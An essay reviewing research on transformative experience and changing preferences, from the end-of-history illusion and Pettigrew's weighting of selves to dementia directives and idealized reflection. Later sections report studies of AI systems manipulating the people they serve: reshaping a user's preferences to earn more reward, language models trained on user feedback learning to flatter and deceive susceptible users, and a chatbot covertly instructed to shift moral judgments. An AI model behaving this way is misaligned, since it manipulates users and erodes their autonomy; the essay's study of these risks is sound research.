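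*The Experience of Deconversion Among Polish Catholic Adolescents* (2025) describes losing a faith as a change in beliefs, moral judgment and dealings with authority, often along with a break from the religious community. People who leave may feel relief but also grief, guilt and loneliness, and a single well-being score would hide this mix. *Losing one's religion* (2026) adds that the social and political weight of religion has made such changes difficult to study empirically.

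The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites experiments on a related experience, in which people took psychedelic drugs in a laboratory and reported both new knowledge and lasting personal change. For conversion, there is no estimate as solid as those for childbirth. Conversion plausibly transforms people's values, since converts often visibly reorganize their lives, but the evidence is largely what they say about themselves.

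### The end of history illusion

Even a modest change could surprise the person it happens to. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) argued that people of all ages know they have changed a lot but expect to change little from now on. In their first study, 7,519 visitors to the website of a French television show filled in a short personality questionnaire. Half of them, chosen at random, filled it in again as they would have ten years earlier, and the other half as they expected to in ten years' time. The researchers compared the predictions of 18-year-olds with the memories of 28-year-olds, and so on up to age 68. At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older remembered.

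Quoidbach and his coauthors got the same result for values, with 2,717 people, and for preferences, with 7,130. The preference questions covered favorite music, food, vacations and hobbies, and the name of the person's best friend, because people are unlikely to misremember such things. Another 170 people said they would pay an average of $129 for a concert in ten years by their current favorite band, but only $80 for a concert next week by their favorite band from ten years ago.

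Critics soon objected to the reliance on memory. Jarrett (2013) wrote in *"The End of History Illusion" illusion* that data on how much people had actually changed would make the effect easier to believe. Quoidbach and his coauthors partly addressed this by comparing their results with an American survey that had tested 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. On a measure of agreement where 1 means no change, the survey's two tests scored 0.52, people's present and remembered personalities 0.51, and their present and predicted personalities 0.65. This implies that people remembered about the right amount of change but predicted too little. However, the surveys used different questionnaires in different countries, and two tests taken years apart will disagree somewhat even if nobody changes.

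The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg found a more basic problem. Let C be the change in a trait over ten years, which may be positive or negative, and let E stand for the average over everything that might happen. People looking back report the size of a change that has occurred, which averages E|C|. People looking forward can only give one best guess, and the size of that guess is |E(C)|. It is always true that

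E|C| ≥ |E(C)|.

Suppose a woman's extraversion is equally likely to rise or fall by two points. Her best guess is no change, so she predicts zero. In ten years she will report a change of two points in one direction or the other. She would seem to suffer from the illusion even though her prediction was sensible. The questions about favorites have a similar flaw. Someone with a 40% chance of changing each of five favorites should answer "the same" every time, yet will change two of them on average.

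One of the original follow-up studies avoids this objection. Researchers simply asked 1,163 people how much they had changed "as a person" and how much they expected to, and they again expected less change than older people remembered. Like the main studies, though, it had no measure of actual change to compare with their answers.

### What people do fail to foresee

Molouki and her coauthors had such measurements, because they had students predict their later answers and then collected those answers. On average, scores moved about 0.7 standard deviations more than the students had predicted. But the students did not underestimate the change on a ten-item personality questionnaire, which was more reliable than the five-item version and was the one Quoidbach and his coauthors had used. Some of the apparent illusion on the other measures may therefore be noise.

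The results are clearer for the direction of change. Students in the one-year study mostly overlooked the possibility of getting worse. Those whose personality scores fell had predicted an average rise of 3.6 points on a 100-point scale, but their scores dropped by 12.3. Those whose scores rose had predicted a gain of 7.7 points and gained 13.1. The students did know something about their futures, since those who improved had predicted more improvement, though anyone who happened to rate themselves unusually low at the start would also tend to rise.

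People's errors in predicting change vary with the subject and with their age. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, used a survey in which 2,390 American adults predicted how satisfied they would be with their lives in ten years, then rated their satisfaction nine years later. Only 36% had predicted too little change, while 38% were accurate and 26% predicted too much. Quoidbach and his coauthors replied that the average amount of change was still larger than people predicted. Busseri and Harris got the same result when they ignored whether satisfaction rose or fell, with a predicted change of 0.82 points and a real one of 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 10. When they counted rises and falls separately, they found that people in their thirties, forties and fifties had expected too much improvement, and people in their seventies too much decline.

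Research on how people forecast their feelings finds that they overestimate the effect of events. They expect a success to make them happy, or a setback to make them miserable, for longer than it does. Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) summarize three explanations in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*. People concentrate on the event and forget everything else that will be going on in their lives. They overlook their ability to cope. They also assume that their present state will last, which psychologists call projection bias. Overestimating the effect of an event can have the same source as underestimating how much one will change. A man who imagines losing his sight may picture his present self, with his present hobbies, in permanent darkness. He overestimates the misery because he underestimates how much his habits and interests will adapt.

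### Does an outside observer do better?

An observer with good statistics could at least correct the students' optimism. Predicting how a particular person will change is harder. *Individual Differences in Event-Related Personality Changes* used eight panels, with 90,934 people, to look for characteristics that predict how someone's personality will change after a life event. Age and life satisfaction were among the repeated predictors. But the typical characteristic explained only 0.16% of the variation, so knowing one of them would hardly improve a forecast. A system with years of detailed records might do better by combining many weak clues. Ordinary observers may do worse. In a survey of 887 Americans, *Personality traits are less stable than people think* found that people believe traits change less over a lifetime than health or well-being, although panel data show changes of similar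 size.

Poonsiriwong and her coauthors let people talk to simulations of their future selves. In December 2025 they reported a randomized study of 192 Americans aged 18 to 28. Each participant described a decision they had not yet made, such as whether to become a doctor or an engineer, and said which option they were leaning toward. They also answered questions about their values and hopes. For most of them, software then aged their photograph by 30 years and cloned their voice, and a language model generated fictional memories of the life that followed each choice. These participants talked with the resulting avatar or avatars for about seven to ten minutes.

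One group of participants met only the self who had chosen option A, and another met only the self who had chosen option B. A third group met both. A fourth met both and a self who had chosen option C, an alternative made up by the system, such as becoming a professor of bioengineering. The control group thought about the decision without an avatar.

| Avatars the participant met | Change measured | With avatars | Control group |
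|---|---|---|---|
| A only | Moved to A | 18.4% | 8.1% |
| B only | Moved to B | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| A and B | Moved to either | 34.2% | 10.8% |
| A, B and C | Chose a new option | 20.0% | 2.7% |

Each group had only 37 to 40 people, and the results were statistically significant by the usual standard for two and three avatars but not for one (p = 0.068 for A and 0.054 for B). The control group never heard of an option C, so some participants who chose it might have done so after just reading about it on a card. People's sense of connection to their future selves rose by similar amounts in every group, so the avatars did not increase it more than ordinary reflection did.

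The study measured the avatars' influence, not their accuracy. The researchers designed every avatar to describe a realistic but happy version of its life, and they warned that the stories were meant to help people imagine a future rather than to predict one. Even so, an avatar that speaks in the participant's own voice as a 50-year-old engineer is more persuasive than a table of salaries. This complicates the idea of an outside observer, because telling people about their future can change which future they choose.

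Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that even better predictions could not settle what it will mean to become the person who lives the predicted life. An AI system might estimate someone's chances of getting into a university, finding work or staying healthy, but Ji warns that a score makes such a future look more settled than it is. Ji borrows the word "opting" from Ullmann-Margalit to mean facing a big decision as one's own. In one of the paper's examples, a student picks computer science because AI has made the degree look valuable, while AI is also reorganizing the entry-level jobs the student hopes to get.

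Ji describes what remains after a forecast as uncertainty, but that word covers two problems. The student may not know whether they will end up loving the work, which they could learn from a good enough forecast. They may also be unable to see what there is to love about it, and even an accurate probability would not help with that. Ji offers an argument rather than data, and it is much more convincing about the second problem.

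### Predicting a change and understanding it

Panel studies, which follow the same people over time, can measure a change after it happens even if no one foresaw it. In these studies, new parents' broad traits and goals change little, whatever the parents expected or remember.

Sometimes people fail to foresee changes in themselves that others could predict. A student who expects to be kinder and more diligent in a year ignores a considerable chance of becoming less so, which a stranger who had read Molouki's results would take into account. The student could correct this mistake with ordinary information, much of it about other people.

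Other changes can't be foreseen, at least with present evidence. A relaxed couple may become anxious parents because their baby falls seriously ill at two months. A man may find a religion because of a stranger who sits next to him on a train. Better models might let an observer give more accurate odds, but much of what the person becomes will depend on events like these that haven't happened yet.

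A person can also foresee a change without understanding it. Suppose a forecaster who is never wrong tells an atheist that he will be devout in ten years, including which prayers he will say and which friends he will lose. He can plan for this, perhaps by turning down a job that requires Sunday work, but the forecast doesn't help him see a reason to pray. He might begin to see one by spending time among believers, or he might not see one until he is a believer himself. A woman who left the church she grew up in could be in the opposite position. She may remember exactly why its services mattered to her but have no idea whether she will go back.

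## When a person's preferences change, which self should count?

When a person's present and future preferences conflict, perhaps the present self should decide because it is making the choice, or perhaps the later self should because it will live the resulting life. It may also be that every self counts to some degree, which would require a way to decide how much weight each one gets.

### Deciding now for someone who will live later

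The case for the present self starts from the fact that only the present self can make the choice. A preference a woman will have in ten years cannot motivate her today unless she already cares about satisfying it. She can still take her future tastes into account. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) imagines Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a theme park at the age of ninety if he pays in an extra £50 now. Erik loves fast rides but expects to dislike them by then, so he would be foolish to pay. This follows from his present preferences, because he wants to go on rides only while he enjoys them.

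Some desires don't depend on our continuing to have them. Derek Parfit, whom Pettigrew quotes, wanted above all to be a poet when he was young, whether or not he would still want it later. Political and moral ideals are usually unconditional too. A socialist who hopes to help the poor hopes to do so even if she later loses interest in them.

On one version of the view that favors later selves, each moment of a life scores well if the person then gets what they want, and the best choice is the one with the highest total score. This version gives the right answer about Erik. It also explains Pettigrew's family joke about a brother who refused to learn to like broccoli because then he would eat it, and he hated it.

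The rule lets people abandon their values too easily. In Pettigrew's example, Aneri has to choose between training as a police officer and working in conservation, which suits her better now. She has read that police training makes people value conformity more, and she expects to end up slightly more satisfied as an officer. Under the rule, she should therefore join the police, however much she would have to change. Pettigrew doubts that someone really values a thing if they would give it up for any value that was easier to satisfy. The rule also gives the wrong answer for Chinara, who longs to have written a novel but will stop caring about it once she has finished. She never gets what she wants while she still wants it, yet it seems reasonable for her to write.

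### The Russian nobleman

Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them, asks her to revoke the document, and says that he releases her from her promise.

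People can normally release others from promises made to them, unless something clouds their judgment. Examples are a smoker who begs for the cigarettes he asked a friend to keep from him, and Odysseus tied to the mast. The nobleman, however, is calm and knows what he wants. Parfit suggests that if his wife still feels bound, it is because she made her promise to the young man she married, and she sees her husband as a later self who cannot speak for him. Parfit compares this to dividing English history into Anglo-Saxon and medieval England. The division reflects how much changed, although in another sense England remained one country.

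This explains why the older man cannot cancel the promise, but if they are different selves, the young man has given away somebody else's inheritance. He could answer that the estates will be his, but then he is treating the older man as himself.

Readers' politics may also affect their judgment of the case. Suppose a young reactionary makes his wife promise never to let him give the land away, and at fifty he becomes a socialist. Many people who side with the young socialist would probably want this man's wife to let him give the land away. If so, their sympathy in the original case is partly for the peasants, which makes it weaker evidence that earlier selves have a special right to bind later ones.

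### Giving every self a weight

Pettigrew's own proposal treats a person as something like a corporation. The present self is its chief executive and makes decisions on behalf of all the past, present and future selves. If Uᵢ(s) is the value that the self at time i places on an outcome s when s is the life the person leads, the value to use in deciding is a weighted average,

U(s) = α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s),

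where the weights α add up to 1. For probabilities, the person simply uses their present beliefs. Pettigrew's reason for the difference is that all the selves want their beliefs to be true, so none can complain if the present self makes its best estimate. They have no such common aim when it comes to values.

Suppose a woman now values life as a parent at 4 and a childless life at 10. If she has a child, she will later value parenthood at 9. If she does not, she will later value childlessness at 7, because some of its pleasures will have faded. With a weight of w on the later self and 1 − w on the present one, the two lives score

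parenthood: 4(1 − w) + 9w = 4 + 5w

childlessness: 10(1 − w) + 7w = 10 − 3w.

| Weight on the later self (w) | Parenthood | Childlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| 0.75 | 7.75 | 7.75 |
| 1 | 9 | 7 |

A woman who counts both selves equally should remain childless. She should have a child only if w is above 0.75, which means her later self matters more than three times as much as her present one.

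The result again depends on measuring both selves' values on a common scale. If the later parent's 9 were a 7 on that scale, parenthood would score 4 + 3w and could not score highest at any weight below 1. One way to fix the scale is to give every self's worst outcome a 0 and its best a 1. Pettigrew rejects this because a man could then raise the value of everything better than torture, such as a lemon ice cream, just by imagining worse and worse tortures.

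### What could fix the weight?

The simplest policy is to give every year of life the same weight. If the woman compares this year with n later years, then w = n/(n + 1), which exceeds 0.75 when n is more than three. Most people deciding whether to have children expect to live for decades, so this policy would nearly always favor their future preferences. Counting past years could change that. Suppose she has forty years ahead of her. If she has held her present values for ten adult years, including this one, w is 40/50, or 0.8, and she should have a child. If she has held them for fifteen years, w is about 0.73 and she should not.

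The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew disagrees, using the example of Blandine, who spent years preparing for a life in music but lost interest two weeks ago and turned to physics. She has a university place only because her earlier self gave up time with friends to practice and study. Pettigrew thinks it reasonable for her to give that self's wishes some weight, as she might honor the wishes of a grandmother who had made sacrifices for her. This claim is plausible but modest, since he says only that she may count her past wishes. He gives no figure for how much ten or fifteen years of them should count.

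Equal weights have another awkward result. Suppose someone rates life in an oppressive society at 2 and life in a slightly freer one at 4. They could help bring about the freer society, or they could learn to approve of the oppression and rate it at 9. Averaged over one past, one present and one future self, giving in scores (2 + 2 + 9)/3, or about 4.3, while resisting scores 4. Pettigrew finds this intolerable. He suggests that people may give more weight to selves who share their memories and beliefs, following Parfit's view that such links matter more than strict identity. He suggests they may also give more weight to selves who share their values.

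Giving more weight to later selves who share the present self's values helps with Fernando's case, which is like the Russian nobleman's but without the wife. Fernando can irrevocably commit 10% of his pension to effective charities, but he expects that when he retires he will want his children to have the money. If later selves counted less only because they were distant in time, a strong enough wish after retirement would always outweigh his present one. On Pettigrew's proposal, a more extreme later wish counts for less because it is further from Fernando's present values. That seems right if he has merely become selfish. But if his later wish is intense because he has fallen ill and badly needs the money, it should hardly count for less.

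Weighting by similarity can also backfire. Suppose the woman gives either later self a weight of 0.7, so that childlessness wins by 7.9 to 7.5. She then decides that the childless later self would be more like her than the parent would, and raises that self's weight to 0.9. Childlessness now scores 7.3, so parenthood wins. Because the childless later self is less enthusiastic about a childless life than she is now, giving that self more weight lowers the score for childlessness.

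Pettigrew concludes that rationality places few limits on the weights. He offers considerations that a person might reflect on, but two people with identical ratings could still reasonably choose different lives. This is tolerable for people deciding for themselves, but much less helpful to anyone who has to decide for somebody else.

### Why later approval is weak evidence

Asking whether a person will be glad afterward does not always settle a choice, so it does not let us avoid the question of how to weight their different selves. Pettigrew gives the case of Deborah, who wants a baby but has a virus. A child she conceives now would very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. She would have a different child if she waited, but either way she would love the child she had and be just as glad of her choice, so her later gladness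 does not favor either option. Pettigrew breaks the tie with her present preference, which is clearly for waiting.

A person might become a monk, a soldier or a father of five, and might come to approve of whichever life he chose. At most one of these lives is the best for him, so if approving of a life meant judging it the best, he would be mistaken in at least two of the three cases.

Approval is evidence that a choice was good only so far as it would have been less likely after a bad one. Suppose that 95% of people approve afterward when a change was good for them, and that 90% approve when it was bad, because the change itself wins them over. Someone who began with even odds and then hears that a person approves should raise the probability that the change was good to only

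0.95/(0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51.

Regret would be more informative, because it would lower the probability to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.10), or about 0.33. Approval is more informative when an experience mainly teaches people something without changing their standards, as when someone tries a food and likes it.

Some choices lead to regret either way. Cheragh, another of Pettigrew's characters, is wondering whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise so much that she will wish she hadn't, but if she doesn't, she will keep her present standards and wish she had. Pettigrew thinks people in her position should ask how highly each later self would rate the life it actually has, not which life it would prefer. He imagines a cafeteria with two menus. The first starts with a pill that makes the diner love lemon sorbet, and love chocolate ice cream even more, and then serves the sorbet.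 The second starts with a pill that makes him hate sorbet, and hate chocolate slightly less, and then serves the chocolate. He will prefer chocolate whichever menu he picks, but he should obviously choose the first.

The weakness of later approval also matters for public policy. Governments sometimes "nudge" people by changing how they present options without removing any, and one test of a nudge is whether people judge that it made them better off. In a later article, Pettigrew discusses an objection by Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that a nudge toward a transformative experience may pass this test only because it changed the values of the people judging it.

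### Preferences that adapt to circumstances

Philosophers and economists had already studied a related problem, in which people come to want only what they can get. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour, Jon Elster called such preferences adaptive and argued that they are a poor basis for measuring welfare. The economist Amartya Sen made a similar point about people in lasting poverty, who may learn to desire little and so appear content. If later satisfaction were the only test, a government could help such people as much by lowering their hopes as by raising their incomes.

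Adaptation isn't always a defect, though. A runner with a ruined knee may take up coaching and come to love it, and nobody would tell her she should keep longing for races. Donald Bruckner defended many adaptive preferences in a 2009 article, using the person's own appraisal of a preference to separate the good ones from the bad. This test works for the runner, but it helps less with someone whose standards have adapted along with their desires, since they will appraise both favorably.

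Another test is whether the preference lasts when the options improve. If girls in a village say they don't want to go to school, someone can open a school and see whether they change their minds. Parenthood doesn't allow this test, because a parent can't go back to a life in which the child never existed. Part of the later parent's 9 may therefore come from adapting to a situation she can't leave, which makes it weaker evidence that she chose well. But this is no reason to take her less seriously once she is a parent, and someone who wants to help her then should help her with the life and the child she has.

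### Advance directives in dementia

An *advance directive* is a document in which people say how they want to be treated if they can no longer decide for themselves. Dementia makes the conflict between selves unusually sharp, because the person who wrote the directive may have dreaded a life that the patient now seems to enjoy.

The best-known case is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom the medical student Andrew Firlik described in 1991. She read mysteries without keeping her place, painted much the same picture again and again, and struck Firlik as one of the happiest people he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that a patient like her had signed a document, while competent, refusing treatment for any other serious illness she developed. He argued that doctors should follow it. He distinguished people's *experiential interests*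 in enjoying what they do from their *critical interests* in their life as a whole going well by their own standards. Margo could no longer form a view of her whole life, so he thought her earlier view still governed it.

Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied in 1995 that Margo's present interests should come first. She argued that people who write directives often know little about what life with dementia would be like for them, and they cannot revise their instructions once they find out. Dresser also doubted that most people care as much as Dworkin supposed about giving their lives a coherent shape. Her point about ignorance resembles Paul's argument about parenthood, but the patient can't later compare the two lives and report back.

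Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that both sides had overlooked what many patients can still do. In her account, a person *values* something if they think it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, or if their sense of their own worth depends on it. A person can do this without remembering their life or seeing it as a whole. One of her examples is a patient who took great pride in helping with a research project and dismissed the day center's other activities as filler. He still had values, though he needed help to act on them. For such patients, Jaworska thought, respect for autonomy supports following their present wishes rather than their old directives.

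Her argument makes part of the dispute depend on whether the individual patient can still value things. If the patient can, both the earlier and the present self have values, and a directive written years ago shouldn't automatically take priority. If the patient has only momentary likes and dislikes, Dworkin's argument is stronger, but doctors who follow it must still let a contented patient die for the sake of standards that no longer mean anything to her, whereas the nobleman's wife only had to disappoint her husband.

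### When an AI can change the preferences it serves

An AI system that talks to someone every day might change what they want, unlike the nobleman's wife, who did not cause him to lose his ideals. The system might do so because the change makes the person easier to satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

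They began with a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. At each step the agent takes an action a in a state s, the world moves to a new state s′, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the result. Carroll and colleagues added a variable θ for the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and moods. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, consists of

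⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩,

where S is the set of states, Θ the set of cognitive states and A the set of actions. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability of each next state of the world *and* of the person. The reward R_θ(s, a, s′) depends on θ, so one event can score well by a person's old preferences and badly by their new ones. If no course of action is best by every θ that the person could reach, Carroll and colleagues call the situation *normatively ambiguous*.

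In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, and the first exposure scores −100 by his present preferences. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further exposure at +100. If the AI stops, he returns to normal. Counting inaction as 0, an AI that scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step gets

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

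from H steps of exposure. It does better by changing Bob whenever H is more than 2. The original Bob would reject the whole plan, and the later Bob would reject any attempt to stop it.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what it means for the AI to be aligned with the person. They used two more examples to show how some of these definitions fail. In one, adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he became one. In the other, clickbait gets a user's attention immediately but later destroys their trust.

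| Definition | Whose preferences score each step | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | The AI gains by making Bob a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so manipulation pays even sooner |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It locks in old views, and it makes Derek a miserable poet |
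| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on that course, and it still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, provided the AI leaves their development unchanged | The AI can often do nothing at all |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, with the future ignored | The AI serves clickbait, and it can't plan ahead |
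| Privileged reward | One set chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often only inaction satisfies them all |

Initial reward is the view that the present self decides, and final reward relies on approval after the fact. Carroll and colleagues put coherent extrapolated volition under privileged reward, since it picks out one idealized set of preferences. ParetoUD is their own cautious proposal. The "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires that the AI's policy π do at least as well as the inaction policy π₀ by every reachable set of preferences:

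EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for all θ in Θ.

Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose one that it could not make better by one set of preferences without making it worse by another. Showing Bob conspiracy theories fails because the original Bob objects. The requirement also becomes stricter as the AI becomes more persuasive, because an AI that could turn Bob into many different people would need the consent of all of them.

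Pettigrew's weighted average would have the same problem. In the parenthood example, an AI could add 3w to the score for childlessness by raising the later childless self's rating from 7 to 10, where w is the weight on that self. If w is positive, the AI therefore has some reason to make that self easier to please. Giving less weight to selves with unfamiliar values would reduce this incentive but might not remove it.

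Simply making the AI plan over a shorter or longer period doesn't help either. Carroll and colleagues studied cases with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible change from one to the other. They proved that an AI maximizing real-time reward will cause the change, given a long enough horizon, if the person could be more satisfied on average afterward than they ever could be before. A short horizon rules out slow manipulation but encourages clickbait.

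The numbers in these toy examples were chosen to show that each definition can fail, so they don't show how often it would. The examples also make the AI's task easier than it really is, because the AI is assumed to know everyone's preferences and how they would change. Even with that knowledge, the difficulty remains, because the numbers don't capture what kind of change it is. Suppose the AI offers Bob physiotherapy, which he dreads until he starts and then wants to continue. The numbers could be the same as in the conspiracy theory example, but most people would want the AI to persuade him to try it.

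Some of these failures have parallels in existing systems. Recommender systems that maximize clicks over time come close to real-time reward. Training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers resembles final reward, and it can teach a model to flatter the people who rate it. In a follow-up paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate the users who were open to it, even when those users made up only 2% of the total, and behaved well with the rest.

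Other researchers have extended the problem from one person to a group. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) warns that an AI might gain by making people's preferences more alike, since similar preferences may be easier to satisfy. It also points out that some preferences concern the order of events, such as having dessert after the main course, so a system that scores each step separately would miss them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) studies whole populations and examines how the strength of alignment interacts with social networks, differences between people and a changing environment.

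Researchers have made less progress on which preferences should count. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which Carroll co-wrote, argues that an AI can deal with a person's ignorance by aiming at what they would want if better informed, but that this doesn't settle what to do when those informed preferences change. *Constructive Alignment* draws a similar lesson from the model. Requiring an AI to satisfy every set of preferences makes alignment trivial unless there is some standard for judging how preferences change. Researchers still have no agreed account of how people's values ought to develop over years with a system that adapts to them.

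## Does long reflection change a person in the same way?

One possible standard is that people's values develop well when they change through learning and careful thought. Full information accounts and coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) both rely on something like this, since they give more weight to a person's judgment after reflection than before it. That is harder to justify if long reflection changes people the way parenthood or conversion can. Someone who reflected for long enough might learn what unfamiliar things are like and come to care about different things, in ways they could not have foreseen.

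### Knowing what other lives are like

If Mary stayed in her black-and-white room and thought for another thousand years, she still wouldn't know what red looks like. So thinking alone is not epistemically transformative in Paul's sense, but it doesn't give a person full information either. On Rawls's and Railton's accounts, a childless woman's idealized self would have to know what raising her own child is like. If Paul is right, that self must have raised one or received something equivalent, such as implanted memories. The idealization would then include a transformative experience, and probably one for every very different life open to her. A further problem is whether one idealized self could know what all those lives are like.

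Paul may be wrong about the limits of imagination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nomy Arpaly thinks people fail to foresee what transformative experiences are like because the details don't occur to them. In the same way, few people have considered that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the stomach. If Arpaly is right, an idealized self with a better imagination could fill in the details of parenthood without becoming a parent.

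However, some details mean little to a person who lacks the right feelings. A man who has never grieved can notice that his widowed neighbor keeps her husband's coat by the door and still not understand why she would be upset if somebody moved it. To understand her, he may need a capacity for attachment that he doesn't have. Giving it to him would probably change what he cares about as well as what he knows.

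### Arguments and core preferences

Thinking often changes what people want without changing what they fundamentally care about. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, Callard (2017) describes visiting relatives in Hungary as a vegetarian and repeatedly refusing the meat they had cooked. She already cared about being a good guest, and decided that a good guest would eat the food and learn to enjoy it. She calls this *self-cultivation*. The person can see in advance what she will gain, because she already holds the value the change serves. If ideal reflection always worked like this, the idealized self would be a more consistent version of the actual person, and the comparison with parenthood would fail.

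Some conflicts have no such solution. Take a man who believes that he must ruin an expensive suit to save a child drowning in front of him, that he may buy the suit instead of paying to save a child far away, and that distance makes no moral difference. (The drowning child is the philosopher Peter Singer's example.) He can't consistently hold all three beliefs, and learning more about the two children may not help him decide which to give up. He might start giving away most of his income, or he might decide that distance matters after all. Either way, an argument would have changed one of his central values.

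Or it might only have changed his opinion about what his values should be. Callard (2018) argues in *The Problem of Self-Creation* that people don't acquire a value just by concluding that they ought to have it. A woman may realize that her feminism commits her to some form of political activism and still feel indifferent to it. So an argument usually transforms a person less than having a child does. But theories of idealization generally ask what the person would *want*, and the woman's conclusion doesn't yet give her a new desire. A procedure that brought her feelings into line with her conclusions would change her more than ordinary thinking does.

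### Does the order matter?

*Path dependence* means that an end state depends on the order in which information and experiences arrive. It is common in ordinary life. A student who meets an inspiring economist in her first year may never take the second-year poetry class that would have changed her life. An idealized self, though, eventually gets all the information and experiences, so one might expect the order to stop mattering.

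It would stop mattering if each piece of information added a fixed amount for or against a conclusion. It might still matter if what people take from a book depends on who they have become by the time they read it. Let x be the share of a person's concern that goes to others rather than to herself. Suppose one book moves any reader halfway from her present x toward 1, and another moves her halfway toward 0. A reader who starts at 0.5 then goes

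altruistic book first: 0.5 → 0.75 → 0.375

egoistic book first: 0.5 → 0.25 → 0.625.

She has read the same two books in both cases, but she ends up mostly selfish in one case and mostly generous in the other. If she keeps rereading them in turn, x approaches a cycle between 1/3 and 2/3, and her values depend on which book she read last. So full information and unlimited time don't guarantee a single result. But the example doesn't show that reflection usually works this way, because real readers get bored, remember the other side's arguments and may settle down.

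Training in philosophy doesn't seem to stop the order of questions from affecting people's answers. In a 2015 paper, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers moral puzzles such as the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people at the expense of one, and varied the order and wording. The philosophers' answers shifted no less than those of other academics, even when the researchers made them wait and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case. These were quick judgments about unusual cases, so they provide little evidence about where years of thought would lead, but they count against the assumption that skilled reflection automatically corrects for question order.

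### The egoist novel and the bliss machine

Even if reflection did reach a stable end, the person might have gone wrong along the way. Two thought experiments from the debate about idealized values illustrate this problem. In the first, a novel with no false statements or errors of logic regularly turns its readers into egoists. A committed altruist learns that it would convert her too. Should her idealized self read it? She now considers the book a kind of brainwashing, but if she read it, she would think it had shown her a better way to live.

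It would help to know how the novel changes her mind. Perhaps it makes her notice that she helps people mainly because she fears their disapproval. She could check that against her own memories, and even as an altruist she might be glad to know it. Or perhaps the egoist hero is so witty and handsome that readers want to be like him. His charm is no evidence that other people's suffering doesn't matter. Most good novels offer both insight and charm, and a reader who has changed her mind may not be able to tell which of them changed it.

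The second case is a machine that produces bliss. People who spend time in it usually come to see that time as the highest good, because it triggers such strong reward signals in the brain. These signals are the same in kind as those that come with travel, good food or love. Someone who cares more about her friends and her work than pleasure learns that the machine would change her priorities too.

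In the machine, she would learn what that much bliss is like. But she would discover nothing about her friends that makes them matter less, so her new ranking goes beyond what she has learned, which is a reason to suspect corruption. However, a new mother also learns nothing about her career that makes it less worthwhile, and few people would call her love for her child a distortion. One could reply that the child is a person with needs, whereas the machine only gives its user pleasure. That seems right, but it relies on a view about which things deserve love, and a hedonist would reject that view because hedonists think pleasure is the only good.

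The change itself doesn't show in either case whether the person has gained insight or lost her way. The novel looks worse if it works through glamour, and the machine looks worse to anyone who already thinks there is more to life than pleasure. If a theory defines a person's values by the outcome of ideal reflection, it would be circular to decide whether the machine belongs in that reflection by appealing to what her idealized self would choose.

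### Persuasion that works whatever the message

One proposed test is whether the persuasion would have worked regardless of its content. If a speaker could have talked an audience into anything, their agreement is weak evidence for his view.

A recent experiment suggests how the test might apply to AI. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral topics. The first chatbot argued for leniency if the participant had rated an act above 5, and for strictness if they had rated it below 5.

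Both kinds of persuasion shifted people's moral ratings. Among the 47 people who came back about two weeks later, the average for acts they had judged harshly fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation, and was 6.81 at the follow-up. Twenty-six people had also judged some acts mildly, and their average for these rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67. Ratings of the acts in the neutral conversations didn't change significantly. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likable and convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that people didn't notice the influence. The chatbot always pushed toward the middle of the scale, so some of the movement could be the usual drift of extreme ratings toward the average, but the researchers report that further analyses ruled this out.

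A chatbot that can make people stricter or more lenient on demand does badly on the test. But a good debating coach can also argue either side of a question, and the listener may learn something true from each speech. The problem with the chatbot is that somebody chose the conclusion first, and the chatbot then looked for ways to lead people to it.

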